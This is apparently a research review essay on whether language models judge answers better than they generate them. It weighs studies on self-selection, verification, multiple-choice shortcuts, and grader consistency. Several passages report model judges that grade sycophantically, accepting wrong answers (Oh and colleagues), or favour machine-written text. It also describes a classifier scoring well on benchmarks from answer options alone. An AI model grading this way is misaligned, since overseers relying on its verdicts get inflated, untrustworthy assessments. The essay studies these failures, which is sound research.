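The researchers defend using a separate program to test judging by arguing that image generators understand images less well than programs built for the purpose. If so, testing Midjourney itself would have produced an even larger gap between the model and people. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that, relative to people, image technology in 2023 was better at drawing than at judging. But it doesn't help show whether a system that generates well also judges well, because we can't infer Midjourney's ability to judge from its success with a caption.

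### Questions about a model's own output

The interrogative evaluation avoids some of these problems, because the questions are about text the model has just written. West and colleagues reversed the tasks in three of the language datasets. With XSum, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an article to fit a given summary, then picked the best-fitting summary from a list. With a dialogue dataset, the model wrote the conversation leading up to a given line, then picked the line that should come next. With HellaSwag, it wrote the beginning of an event, then picked the ending. West and colleagues kept only the texts that workers had approved.

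Both models often made mistakes, and workers who answered the same questions about the same texts consistently did better. The questions were still multiple-choice with a single right answer, so this evidence isn't completely different in kind from the selective evaluation. For XSum, the right answer was the summary the model had received before it wrote the article.

West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. This is plausible for simple questions, since people usually remember what they have just written and can reread it. But people sometimes judge their own work poorly. In the experiment on lazy reasoning, for example, participants rejected their own arguments. Nobody knows how often writers would have picked the expected ending for their own stories, particularly when another option also made sense.

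The paper also includes some stories by GPT-4, with questions that West and colleagues wrote by hand. In one story, three friends build a house "after years of saving money and sketching designs", and Bob, an architect, sketches a two-storey country house. GPT-4 answered that Bob sketched the house once. West and colleagues counted this as an error because he must have sketched many designs over the years. A strict reader could defend the answer, since the story mentions only one sketch by Bob himself.

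Another question was whether the plumbing came before or after the walls and roof. GPT-4 answered "after", apparently following the order of the story, although builders usually put pipes in before they finish the walls. This is a clearer failure of common sense. West and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate mistakes, so we can't tell from them how common such mistakes were.

For images, the researchers asked 1,871 questions about pictures that Midjourney had drawn from 100 captions. People answered 96% to 98% correctly, depending on the source of the captions. The best version of BLIP-2, a program for answering questions about images, got 85% to 91%. Two chatbots did worse, with Microsoft's BingChat scoring 80% to 87% and Google's Bard 56% to 74%, even though their scores left out pictures they refused to discuss. As with CLIP, none of these systems had drawn the pictures.

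#### When GPT-4 checked its own writing

One test of GPT-4's own output had the opposite result. West and colleagues asked it to write text that obeyed exact rules, with 13 kinds of rule and 50 examples of each. An easy rule was to use the words "soft", "beach" and "math" in one sentence. A harder one was to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" third, "beach" seventh and "math" tenth. They then asked GPT-4 whether its text obeyed the rule.

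GPT-4 was often better at checking whether text followed the rules than at writing text that followed them. West and colleagues suggest this is because precise rules are easy to check but make it hard to write freely.

The formula compares models with people, so this result doesn't contradict it. West and colleagues call the checking "trivial for humans", so people might have beaten GPT-4 at it by a wide margin, but they didn't measure this. The result shows that GPT-4's level gap could favour judging or generating, depending on the task. They also plotted GPT-4's accuracy separately for texts that obeyed the rules and texts that broke them, so a checker that rejected everything would not look accurate.

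### What survives

The best-supported finding is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write a text that people approved of and still answer questions about it less accurately than people who had only read it. The readers and the models answered the same questions about the same text, so the comparison doesn't depend on who wrote a dataset's reference answers. The finding shows that, in 2023, a good text from these models was weaker evidence of understanding than many readers would have assumed.

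The selective evaluation supports a more modest claim. On most of the datasets, at least one model's own answers were acceptable more often than the reference answers were, but that model matched the answer key less often than a panel of careful workers did. Doubtful keys and the majority vote probably widened the panel's lead but may not explain all of it. GPT-4 still trailed people by 4.5 points on the SocialIQA questions that Palta and colleagues found no reason to doubt, though that sample is too small to be conclusive.

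The claim that generating and judging are more closely linked in people than in models has much less support. West and colleagues didn't measure the link in any individual person, and the steeper slope could come from how they scored human generation. The difference may well be real, though, and the exam studies give independent evidence of a close link in people when both tasks draw on the same knowledge.

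These results all come from systems available in the summer and early autumn of 2023. West and colleagues tested only two language models, both without worked examples, and reasoning models weren't yet available. They expected the paradox to be stronger in smaller or weaker models, because GPT-3.5 often showed it more clearly than GPT-4 did. If that trend continued, the paradox should be weaker in later models.

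## Do language models judge better or worse than they generate?

West and colleagues compared models with people, but a model can judge worse than people do and still judge better than it generates. Anyone who has a model grade its own answers also needs to know how the two abilities compare within that model. Self-grading assumes that grading is easier than answering. Bandyopadhyay (2026) tests that assumption in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, using questions about material supplied to the model with the question.

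Studies since 2022 seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models had to judge and how researchers scored their judgements.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

One way to measure a model's judgement is to test whether the model can use it to improve its answers. The model answers the same question several times and keeps the answer it rates highest. If the kept answers are right more often than randomly chosen ones, the model can to some extent tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

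This gain shows that a model judges better than chance, but it doesn't measure the level gap, and the model may still be a much worse judge than generator. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, on every question and every try. If it answers each question twice, both answers are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If it then picks the right answer in 60% of these mixed pairs, where chance is 50%, its accuracy rises from 60% to about 65%. But after correction for guessing, its score for judging the mixed pairs is only 20%.

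Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured gains of this kind in five OpenAI models of differing ability. They trained each model to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. One question was about the setting of a story whose king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The answer was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game.

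Saunders and colleagues compared three scores for each model:

- **Generation** was the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination** was the quality of the better of two answers, according to the model's own probability that each had flaws.
- **Critique** was the quality of the better of two answers, according to the model's written criticisms. A person decided whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was.

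Choosing between two answers consistently beat writing one, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. Saunders and colleagues expected this because even picking at random would do no worse on average.

On summaries and a type of logic puzzle, the models chose better answers when they relied on their own probabilities than when they relied on their critiques. On six-digit addition and a reading test, relying on critiques worked better. The gap on summaries was about the same for weak and strong models. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that even large models know about flaws that they don't put into words.

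They also mention that a model might reject a summary without having found anything wrong with it. The training summaries came from various people, and the model might recognise one writer's style and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to be poor. The scores for summaries are also less reliable because they depend on people who overlooked many flaws. People found about 50% more flaws with help from model-written critiques.

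### When choosing did not reliably help

Two years later, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found much less benefit. They gave 14 models school maths problems, trivia questions, a test of truthfulness and open-ended instructions. Each model wrote several answers to each question, then compared them side by side and picked the best.

In 54 of the paper's 56 comparisons, the answers the models picked were not reliably better than randomly chosen ones. On the maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 93.6% with random choice to 94.3% when it picked the answers. On trivia, the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B, a small model, fell from 37.1% to 20.2%.

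"Not reliably better" is a weaker claim than "no better". Jiang and colleagues assumed that choosing doesn't help, and rejected that assumption only when a gain was too large to attribute to chance. The largest LLaMA-2 model gained 2.2 points on the maths problems, but there were only 1,319 problems, so the gain could have been luck. The two gains that passed the test were both on trivia, which had 17,944 questions, enough to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points easily.

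Four of the strongest models, including GPT-4 Turbo, gained from choosing among their own answers in 14 of their 15 comparisons. That would be very unlikely if choosing made no difference, although the comparisons aren't independent because the models answered the same questions. So the stronger models of 2024 could probably pick out their better answers, but only slightly better than chance.

Jiang and colleagues tried to help LLaMA-2 chat models choose better by showing them more worked examples and examples with written reasoning, but neither helped consistently. Making the wrong answers more obviously wrong did help. For the trivia questions, they replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to a different question, so that a question about a river might have a composer among its options. The models then chose far better than they generated, so results from the same models on the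 same dataset can support opposite conclusions, depending on how easy the wrong answers are to rule out.

Two other models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and truthfulness even with their own wrong answers as options. Flan-T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and neither model learned purely by predicting the next word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training may favour generating over judging, but caution that the Flan models were also trained on different data from the others.

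### Tasks on which filtering helps

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found clearer gains, but only on some tasks. They tested base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and rated them, and the researchers discarded the answers with low ratings. The paper defines the "generation-verification gap" as

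accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

Despite its name, this is a gain from selection, like those in the two earlier studies, not a difference between verification and generation scores.

On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from rating answers with nearly every rating method. Medium and large models always gained when they wrote out their reasoning before rating an answer. With some methods, the gain, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the computing used in pretraining.

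The results for trivia and Sudoku were quite different. The table shows them for three Qwen-2 models, where "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy before filtering | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia: gain from filtering, in points | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy before filtering | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
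| Sudoku: gain from filtering, in points | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

As Song and colleagues had expected, checking added little on trivia, because a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor recognise it. This isn't a strict rule, since Jiang and colleagues found two reliable gains on trivia. Their model saw its answers together, and an answer that appeared several times may have been a useful clue.

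The Sudoku result is more surprising. Checking a completed four-by-four grid is trivial for a person, yet only the largest models benefited. A task that is easy to check in principle therefore isn't necessarily easy for a given model to check. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that models had probably seen, during training, many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking Sudokus. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

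When Song and colleagues used one model to rate another's answers, stronger judges produced larger gains in accuracy, but stronger generators led to smaller gains because their mistakes were harder to detect. As a model improves, it therefore gets better at judging, but its own answers also become harder to judge. This may help explain why the gains don't keep growing as models get larger.

Combining different kinds of check helped somewhat. In one set of tests with the largest Qwen-2 model, keeping only the answers that passed one of three rating methods raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the method, and keeping only those that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points. When the researchers trained models on the answers they had kept and repeated the process, the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

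### Why the three studies look so different

Saunders and colleagues trained their models to spot flaws, using people's judgements as examples, while Jiang and colleagues asked existing models to choose. Some of the difference between their results may come from this training. The two studies also collected judgements differently. Saunders and colleagues read the probability that the model gave to "yes, this answer has flaws", while Jiang and colleagues used the model's reply. Hu and Levy found that knowledge can be present in a model's probabilities but missing from its reply.

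Picking the single best answer is also harder than throwing out the worst ones. Jiang and colleagues make this point by comparing their test with an earlier system that learned from its own ratings. That system only had to rank a high-scoring answer above a low-scoring one, whereas their own test required picking the best of several similar answers. Song and colleagues' filtering is closer to the easier task. They also averaged over 128 answers to each question, so they could measure small gains more precisely.

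The findings of the two 2024 studies are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, weak models often gained nothing by judging their own answers, and the strongest models made small gains on maths. In Jiang and colleagues' study, these gains were about 1 point or less, and each could have been due to chance.

### Passing the test without reading the question

A model's own wrong answers are often plausible, at least to that model. The wrong options in a published multiple-choice test may be much easier to reject, sometimes without reading the question.

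In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another. The last column of the table shows their results after the correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
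|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA-v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options instead of four. MMMU-Pro has questions about images, which the classifier never saw.

The classifier could do this only because right and wrong options differ in ways unrelated to the question. For example, the right answer in the original TruthfulQA was often the odd one out, so its makers released a version with only two options. Language models wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written this way are easier to tell apart from genuine answers. Adding them made a random guess less likely to be right, but it also made the right answer easier to find without the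 question.

A program could get at least 41% on MMLU-Pro without judging whether any option answers the question. But these figures don't show how much of a model's usual score comes from shortcuts. The classifier had special training on each benchmark, and without it the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may answer it properly and ignore the shortcuts.

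A higher score on multiple choice than on open-ended questions doesn't by itself show that models judge better than they generate. The extra points could come from judgement, lucky guesses or shortcuts, and correcting for guessing removes only the lucky guesses. Anyone using such a score as evidence of judgement needs to know how well a program can do when it sees the answer options but not the question.

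Shortcuts don't explain West and colleagues' findings in the same way, because their models chose *worse* than people, and shortcuts could only have helped a model that used them. HellaSwag was one of their datasets, so GPT-4 may have had such clues and still matched the answer key less often than the workers did.

### The same questions in three formats

Chandak and colleagues also compared discrimination, verification and generation on the same benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in the maths dataset MATH. They tested verification by giving the model each option separately to label as correct or incorrect.

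Models scored much higher on multiple choice than on generating or verifying answers. Judging by multiple-choice scores, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had almost mastered both benchmarks, but even models with 32 billion parameters generated correct answers only about 60% of the time. Verification scores were close to generation scores, though smaller models did worse at verifying.

Models do better on multiple choice partly because the options can reveal a mistake. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually tried to solve the problem first, as if there were no options. If their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or evaluated each option in turn. A model that has to write its own answer or verify a single candidate gets no such warning.

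The close match between verification and generation depends partly on the scoring. A model got credit for verification only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. If it judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right on only 60% of questions. Scoring each judgement separately would give 95%, but that would also be misleading, since a model that rejected every option would score 90%. The result shows that sorting a whole list without mistakes is about as hard as producing the answer, but not that checking a single answer is as hard.

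A model can have similar average scores for generation and verification but succeed on different questions in each. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 52% on the maths problems for generation and about 50% for verification. Scott's π measures agreement on individual problems, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was only 0.43 between generation and verification. Between generation and multiple choice it was 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems that it couldn't solve on its own.

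#### Judging with the answer in hand

A model judges answers far better when it has the correct answer to compare them with. On the maths problems, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, judged another model's answers. Its agreement with the true results was 0.72 unaided and 0.98 when it had the correct answers. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the same help.

Recognising that two answers mean the same thing is a third task, easier than either verifying or generating for questions like these, because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem. Studies that report that models are excellent judges may have tested this ability, which is only weak evidence that a model can recognise a good answer on its own.

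Model judges tend to be too generous when they aren't shown the correct answer. On questions from MMLU-Pro and another science test, more than 80% of the errors made by two strong judges, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, came from accepting answers that people had marked wrong.

Chandak and colleagues could make these comparisons only for questions with a single right answer that a reader can work out without seeing the options. This excluded more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions they considered and raised the share of questions from science and engineering. The results may not apply to stories, summaries or other work that can be good in many ways.

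### Reasoning models and Victorian prose

The most recent evidence comes from a paper of that kind, *Chronologic*, published in September 2026. It has 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Some ask for facts, some for missing words or sentences, and some for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have written at the time, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. The correct answers come from books and documents of the period.

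The best models now do very well on the factual questions, but writing a convincing passage is harder. GPT-5.6 scored highest at 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, while authentic passages average 90. The models often exaggerated the features of old prose. They used "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and made female characters too pious.

The paper had models choose between an authentic answer and one of their own low-scoring answers. Reasoning models rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, so the range is 42% to 68% on a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect record scores 100%.

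*Chronologic* contrasts this with West and colleagues' claim that models learn generation more effectively than understanding. It suggests the difference may arise because reasoning models have changed the balance between the two abilities, or because imitating the past is an unusual task that is much easier to criticise than to perform.

The two studies answer different questions, so their results contrast less sharply than they seem to. West and colleagues asked whether models judge worse than people who generate equally well. *Chronologic* didn't measure how well people do, so its models might still judge worse than people who write equally well. Its result does conflict with the simpler idea that a model can't judge better than it writes.

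The test also has features that make judging easier. It included only answers that the scoring system had already marked as poor, so the models didn't have to distinguish a good imitation from an authentic passage. And as with MMLU-Pro, the options can contain clues that have nothing to do with the question. A model could have chosen the authentic passage because it read less like a chatbot's writing, without considering whether it answered the question. For another part of the benchmark, the researchers trained a small program to tell authentic period prose from model-written imitations using the passage alone, and it was right 88% of the time.

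Here, though, the clue is partly legitimate, because an answer that sounds like a chatbot is a bad imitation of an 1870s fashion writer. *Chronologic* also reports that strong reasoning models could often explain what was wrong with their answers and point to signs of pastiche. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues' models had more trouble describing the flaws in a summary, but the tasks are too different to show how much models have improved.

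Errors in the scoring probably made the models look worse at judging than they were. If the system had wrongly marked a good answer as poor, a model that preferred it to the authentic one would have been counted as mistaken. Such errors are likely because quality on this task is hard to judge. When six people ranked pairs of model-written answers, they agreed with one another on 67% of the pairs and with the automatic scores on 69%.

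### Which pattern holds for current models

The format of the judging task explains more of the disagreement than anything else.

| What the model has to do | Result | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an answer with the correct one | Almost always succeeds | 2025 models |
| Pick the right answer from a test's own options | Much easier than generating | 2025 models |
| Reject its own poor answer in favour of an authentic one | Right 71% to 84% of the time, with chance at 50% | Reasoning models up to September 2026 |
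| Accept the right option and reject all the others, one at a time | About as hard as generating | 2025 models |
| Pick the best of its own answers | Little or no better than picking at random | Models up to early 2024 |

The tasks near the top give the judge more help, either by supplying the right answer or by making the wrong ones easy to reject. A model that picks among its own answers gets the least help, because the right answer may not be among them and the wrong ones are mistakes the model was likely to make.

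How much judging helps also depends on the subject. It helps most where a model can check an answer by reasoning about it, as in maths, and least where the model either knows a fact or doesn't. The length of the answer probably matters too, but these studies provide little evidence of this because none varied length while keeping the task the same. In *Chronologic*, the models did worse on passages than on missing words and phrases, but passages are harder to write for reasons besides length. Jiang and colleagues' models gained nothing on average by choosing among their own answers, whether the answers were short or longer and open-ended.

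Stronger models tend to be better judges of their own answers, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from reasoning. The models Chandak and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro could write out long chains of reasoning, but verification was still about as hard for them as generation. In *Chronologic*, the reasoning models were also newer and stronger in other ways. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it.

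The best-supported pattern for the models of 2026 is that they can tell a good answer from a poor one more easily than they can write a good one, provided they see both. The evidence is mainly one benchmark with an unusual subject, though the 2025 multiple-choice results fit the same pattern. There is much less reason to think that current models verify a single answer more reliably than they generate one. A model has to verify a single answer when it checks its own work and has nothing to compare it with. All of these comparisons are about text, so they don't show whether a model that both makes and interprets images can recognise its own failed pictures.

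## Does a model that generates well also judge well, and if not, why?

A model that judges better than it generates on average may still misjudge answers to questions it can answer itself. Lin and colleagues found that generating and judging were more closely linked across models than across individual questions. Most other studies find the same contrast, and some help explain it.

### Grading answers to questions the model knows

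*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 on 905 trivia questions. Each model then graded the answers of the other two and of Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, without seeing the correct answers.

A model that has answered a question correctly should accept right answers to it and reject wrong ones. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

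| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, when the grader had answered correctly | 86% | 79% | 91% |
| Right answers accepted, when the grader had answered wrongly | 73% | 78% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted, when the grader had answered correctly | 68% | 20% | 84% |

GPT-4 and PaLM-2 accepted right answers about equally often whether or not they had answered the question correctly themselves. Oh and colleagues call this grading unfaithful because the grades don't follow from the knowledge that the model's own answers seemed to show. They suggest the models may be sycophantic, meaning too ready to accept whatever answer they are shown.

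That fits PaLM-2, which accepted nearly everything. GPT-4 was much stricter, so it may have recognised some answers that it couldn't recall, as people do in multiple-choice exams. But the middle row covers only 45 answers for GPT-4, all of them right, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would also have accepted wrong answers to those questions.

The bottom row is stronger evidence that generating and judging are weakly linked. GPT-3.5 accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. It could have rejected almost all of them by comparing them with its own answers, so it evidently didn't grade that way.

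The paper's headline result, that models grade less accurately than they answer, is less secure. GPT-3.5 answered 79% of the questions correctly and graded 62% of answers correctly on average, but its grading accuracy varied widely depending on whose answers it graded. It graded 78% of GPT-4's answers correctly and only 33% of Vicuna's. A grader that accepted every GPT-4 answer would have been right 88% of the time.

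### Models that contradict their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models contradict themselves this way.

A model that approved all its own answers would look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Li and colleagues sometimes asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer, which it then had to reject. In other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. In both kinds of task, guessing gives a consistency of about 50%.

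For arithmetic, this measure is close to coupling. A model that approves its own answer has succeeded in both roles if the answer is right and failed in both if it is wrong. If it rejects its answer, it has succeeded in only one.

GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, or about 52% after correction for guessing. It reached 95% on trivia but 76% on arithmetic. It scored 52%, barely above chance, on a task in which it first wrote as a character whose beliefs conflicted with the assignment, such as a gun-control advocate asked to praise the right to bear arms, and then judged which of two characters was more likely to have written the text.

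A contradiction doesn't show whether the model failed at generating or at judging. In the paper's example of this task, the text praises the right to bear arms, and the model correctly says that a supporter of that right probably wrote it. The error was in the writing, which didn't reflect the character.

### Speaking and listening

The results for the 14 models Sieker and Zarrieß tested are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that the two roles are "only weakly aligned". Besides the tasks on false assumptions and on phrases like "a sun", the models did a deduction task, in which they either judged whether a conclusion followed from some statements or filled in a missing colour so that it did. The table gives the conditional difference for some of the models, in percentage points. It is positive if a model generated better on the items it judged correctly than on the others.

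| | False assumptions (two datasets) | "A sun" or "the sun" | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 and 0 | −30 | −55 |
| LLaMA-8B | −16 and −17 | −6 | 3 |
| Phi-4 | not tested | −22 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 94 and 56 | −36 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | −3 | 48 |

No model showed a close link between judging and generating on every task. GPT-4o's judgements strongly predicted its success at deduction, but on "a sun" it did worse on the items it had judged correctly than on those it had misjudged.

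The experimental design may explain some of these numbers. In the false-assumption task, the judge decided whether an answer accepted or rejected the assumption, and only rejections counted as good answers. Sieker and Zarrieß describe the judged answers only as model-generated. If GPT-4o was judging its own answers, it could have called them all rejections and been right about all the good ones and none of the bad ones. That would produce a 100-point difference without any skill at judging. Similarly, students who approved all their own puzzle answers would have seemed to judge as well as they solved.

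The prompt in this task told the judge which assumption was false, but the speaker had to notice it without help. This extra information may explain some of the models' higher scores as judges.

The negative figures for "a sun" don't necessarily mean that judging well interferes with writing well. The models were better at supplying "a" where it was right than "the" where that was right. If they were better at judging the sentences that needed "the", this contrast between the two kinds of sentence would produce negative figures even if the skills were unrelated within each kind. Sieker and Zarrieß studied only the models' behaviour and leave the cause open.

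Several models also ignored the instructions about how to reply. On deduction, the researchers could interpret only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements, so its apparent coupling of 60 points means little.

### Better writers are usually better judges

The link between generating and judging well is much closer across models. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models twice, once by how well they responded to users' requests and once by how well they judged other responses. For the first ranking, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of an older version of GPT-4. For the second, the models had to predict GPT-4o's verdicts.

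On 500 mostly technical requests, the rankings of models as generators and as judges had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. On 805 more open-ended requests, the correlation was 0.84. But these figures exclude more than half of the comparisons, those in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places. Including them lowers the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74. The excluded pairs may have been too similar for any judge to separate, so the lower figures probably understate the link and the higher ones apply only to clear cases.

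Using GPT-4o as the standard for both roles could create a correlation, because a model with similar preferences will write responses that GPT-4o rates highly and also judge responses as GPT-4o does. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared judging scores with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' responses. Across 23 models, the correlation was 0.86 when GPT-4o's verdicts were the standard for judging, 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were, and 0.81 when a set of human preferences was. In the last comparison, people set the standard for both roles, so preferences shared among models can't explain the correlation.

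General ability probably explains much of the link between generating and judging well. The 23 models ranged from Gemma 2 2B, a very small one, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a stronger model tends to do better at almost everything. The link is less reliable for choosing between two particular models. People ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses well above Mistral Small's, but Mistral Small agreed with GPT-4o's judgments more often. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments were used as the standard instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the better judge.

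A model can probably judge well without generating equally well. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model specifically to judge, which would raise its judging score without improving its responses much.

### A preference for machine writing

The standard matters most where quality is partly a matter of taste. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human-written short stories from an online forum and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The table shows the average ratings for five of these qualities.

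| | People rating human stories | People rating model stories | Judge rating human stories | Judge rating model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

On nine of the 11 qualities, people's ratings showed no clear difference between the two sets of stories. On the other two, authenticity and elaboration, people rated the models' stories higher. The judge rated the models' stories higher on all 11 and gave every one of those stories full marks for creativity.

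The judge's bias is less extreme than this summary suggests. For overall creativity, its ratings of the two sets differed by 0.10 points, and people's differed by 0.11. The judge's difference was statistically clear because its ratings hardly varied, while people's varied a lot. But on novelty and authenticity, it favoured the models' stories much more than people did.

The judge's ratings of the human stories also agreed poorly with people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the human averages were noisy and even an excellent judge would have had a low correlation with them. Translation may also have affected the ratings, since over 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers and those who chose Italian read the human stories in machine translation.

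Tutone and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, as a judge, preferred machine writing in general. They call this self-preference, although Llama hadn't written any of the stories. Liu and colleagues' results come closer to self-preference in the strict sense. When GPT-4o judged the responses of 23 models, it ranked an earlier version of itself first, while people ranked two of Google's models above that version. The two versions share much of their training and may therefore have similar standards for a good response, so GPT-4o could have made this choice without recognising its own writing.

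Either kind of preference makes a model a bad judge of its own work, because the model gives high ratings to the same habits that produced the work. When a model's verdicts are used as the standard, such a preference can also make generating and judging look more closely linked than they are.

### Is the training to blame?

West and colleagues suggest that models' ability to generate could differ from their ability to understand because of what training rewards, whose writing the models learn from and how much of it they see. They don't test these explanations.

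The first explanation, that language models acquire judgement only as a by-product of learning to predict text, is incomplete. Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated model that rarely generates errors must also separate typical errors from valid text fairly well by its probabilities. Learning to predict text therefore gives a model some ability to judge, but it may not teach the model to use that ability when someone asks it to judge.

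The best test of whether training matters is Li and colleagues' method, consistency fine-tuning. They had Alpaca-30B, an open model, generate answers and then judge them. They kept only the cases where the answer and the judgement agreed, trained the model on those and repeated the process. They never told the model which answers were correct.

After three rounds, average consistency had risen from 65% to 94%. Training on all the cases, including the contradictions, left it at 63%, so the improvement came from leaving out the contradictions rather than from extra training. When the model was trained on some styles of writing, its consistency on other styles also rose, from 66% to 87%.

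On trivia, the model's consistency rose from 80% to 96%, but the share of questions it answered correctly rose only from 66% to 68%, and its accuracy as a judge from 65% to 70%. It had mostly learned to make the same mistakes when answering and when judging. It improved much more on writing in character, where its writing score doubled from 42% to 84% and its accuracy as a judge rose from 82% to nearly 100%.

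Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each role can gain from the other. If a model is much better at one role, the cases where its generating and judging agree mostly reflect that role's strengths, so training on them improves only the weaker role. If the two roles have different strengths, both can improve. On trivia, only judging was better after training on the cases of agreement than after training on all the cases.

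This experiment shows that training can change how closely the two roles agree, at least in one model from 2023. It doesn't show that predicting text caused the disagreement, since training can reduce the disagreement without reversing its cause. To test the cause, researchers would need to train similar models on the same text with different objectives. Jiang and colleagues' results for the Flan models can't settle this, because those models were also trained on different data.

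### Many authors and a great deal of text

A person writes with one set of opinions. A language model learns to continue text by experts, beginners and people who are joking, so it may be able to imitate all of them without determining which is right. It could write an expert's answer to a question and then judge that answer as a beginner would.

If this explanation is right, a model should judge better when the prompt specifies whose judgement to imitate. Tutone and colleagues told their judge to be an objective evaluator, and it still favoured machine writing. But they didn't test the same judge without this instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat. None of these studies tests the explanation directly.

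The third explanation is that models are trained on far more text than anyone could read. They may therefore be able to produce good work by imitating many similar examples, where a person with fewer examples would have to understand the subject. If so, the gap between how well models generate and how well they judge should be largest for familiar kinds of writing and, other things being equal, in models trained on the most text.

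The comparisons between models don't fit the second prediction well. In West and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 often showed the paradox more clearly than GPT-4. Sieker and Zarrieß found that the larger commercial models tended to perform more similarly in the two roles than the small open ones. But these comparisons can't rule the explanation out, because a fair test would vary only the amount of training text, and stronger models usually differ in size and later training too.

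Exposure could also explain why models favour machine writing. A model assigns high probability to text that resembles its own, and it may rate such text higher simply because it is familiar. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the words low probability. The judge's ratings for all 11 qualities, even surprise and originality, were lower for stories with higher perplexity.

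We would expect this if the judge gave higher ratings to familiar text. However, people also tended to give slightly lower ratings to stories with high perplexity, perhaps because predictable sentences are easier to read. A story can also surprise its readers with a twist told in ordinary words. The correlation is therefore only weak evidence that familiarity biased the judge's ratings.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the verdict

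Another possibility is that models have the information they need to judge but don't use it in their replies, as Hu and Levy found when they compared models' replies with the probabilities the models assigned to text.

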